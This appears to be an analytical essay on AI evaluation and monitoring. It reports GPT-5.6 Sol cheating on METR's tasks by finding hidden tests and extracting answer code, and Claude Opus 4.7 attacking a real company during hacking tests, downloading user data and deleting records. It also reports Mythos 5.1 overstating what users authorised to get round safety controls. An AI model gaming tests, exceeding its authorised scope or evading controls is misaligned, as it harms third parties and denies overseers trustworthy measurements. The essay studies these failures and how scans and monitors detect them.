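In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depends on correctly judging which attempts succeeded, and GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated to complete the tasks.

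METR (2026) reports detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In some cases the model found out about hidden tests that would check its work, and in another it extracted code that revealed the expected answer.

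METR doesn't explain in its report how it detected the cheating, or how much of that work people did and how much a model grader did. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, which may have helped. The case shows that an automatic score can be badly wrong, but not that people are better than software at noticing the error.

METR had three ways to treat the attempts it had identified as cheating.

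| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

How METR counts cheating can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours, and it solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last method would put the model's time horizon above 20 hours.

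None of the three methods shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks, which may underestimate it if it had just found a shortcut. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

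If METR had accepted every passing result, its estimate would have been about 24 times as high as with its usual method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lower estimate put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the higher one was nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other test results from OpenAI, so the cheating made METR, an independent evaluator, more dependent on the company it was evaluating.

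METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, detected similar misconduct and shared what it found, which suggested that it would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It added that ordinary pre-release testing can't settle this question, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

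More staff might have helped METR indirectly, by writing tasks that are longer and harder to exploit. Such tasks would give better measurements, but METR's difficulty in hiring researchers probably slows the work of writing them.

### Incidents that people missed and a scan found

The best documented case of automated review finding what people had missed comes from Anthropic. During the company's pre-release hacking exercises, Claude broke into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic learned of this only later. In one case, in each of four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.

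Anthropic found the first three incidents in July 2026 by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The runs containing the incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a person would need a long time to read even one closely.

That search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out some of the transcripts that had involved internet access. Anthropic discovered the omitted set in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. Scanning it revealed the incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

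Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This result is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. Anthropic knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, and the initial scan might have missed a different kind of failure. Claude was also reviewing transcripts from other Claude models, and Anthropic had already seen a monitor accept Mythos 5's excuses.

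Monitoring real use can also find problems that audits understate. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5. But when Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised.

Automated tests can also catch dangerous behaviour before a release, once people know what to look for. After the summer's incidents, UK AISI tested Astra in simulations before its release. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's two previous models.

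UK AISI also responded to its incident with more automation. It is building real-time monitoring into future tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had already scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar conduct. UK AISI has also stopped routinely allowing internet access in its hacking tests. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Such protection does not depend on people or software predicting what a model will do.

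### Why incidents can't settle which method is better

People can report only the failures they notice, and the known cases were fairly easy to spot. Millions of people could see ChatGPT's flattery, Mythos 5 triggered a security alarm, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly. A model that gave slightly biased advice or introduced small, plausible errors into code might never appear in an incident report.

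Incident reports also leave out successes. If an automated audit finds a fault during training and the lab fixes it, or an expert's objection stops a bad release, there is no incident to investigate. The reports therefore make both people and automated tests look less effective than they are, and nobody knows which is underestimated more.

More experts would not necessarily have caught a failure that an automated test missed. To find out, researchers would have to give experts the evidence that was available before the incident, mixed with similar evidence about harmless models, without telling them which was which. Reading the Mythos 5 transcripts now is much easier than judging them beforehand, because everyone knows what happened.

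The same caution applies when software finds something that people missed. Anthropic's scan found attacks that had gone unnoticed for months, but the company doesn't report that experts had read those transcripts and judged them harmless. If nobody had read them, the scan shows that checking every transcript is useful, but it doesn't show that Claude judges them better than a person would.
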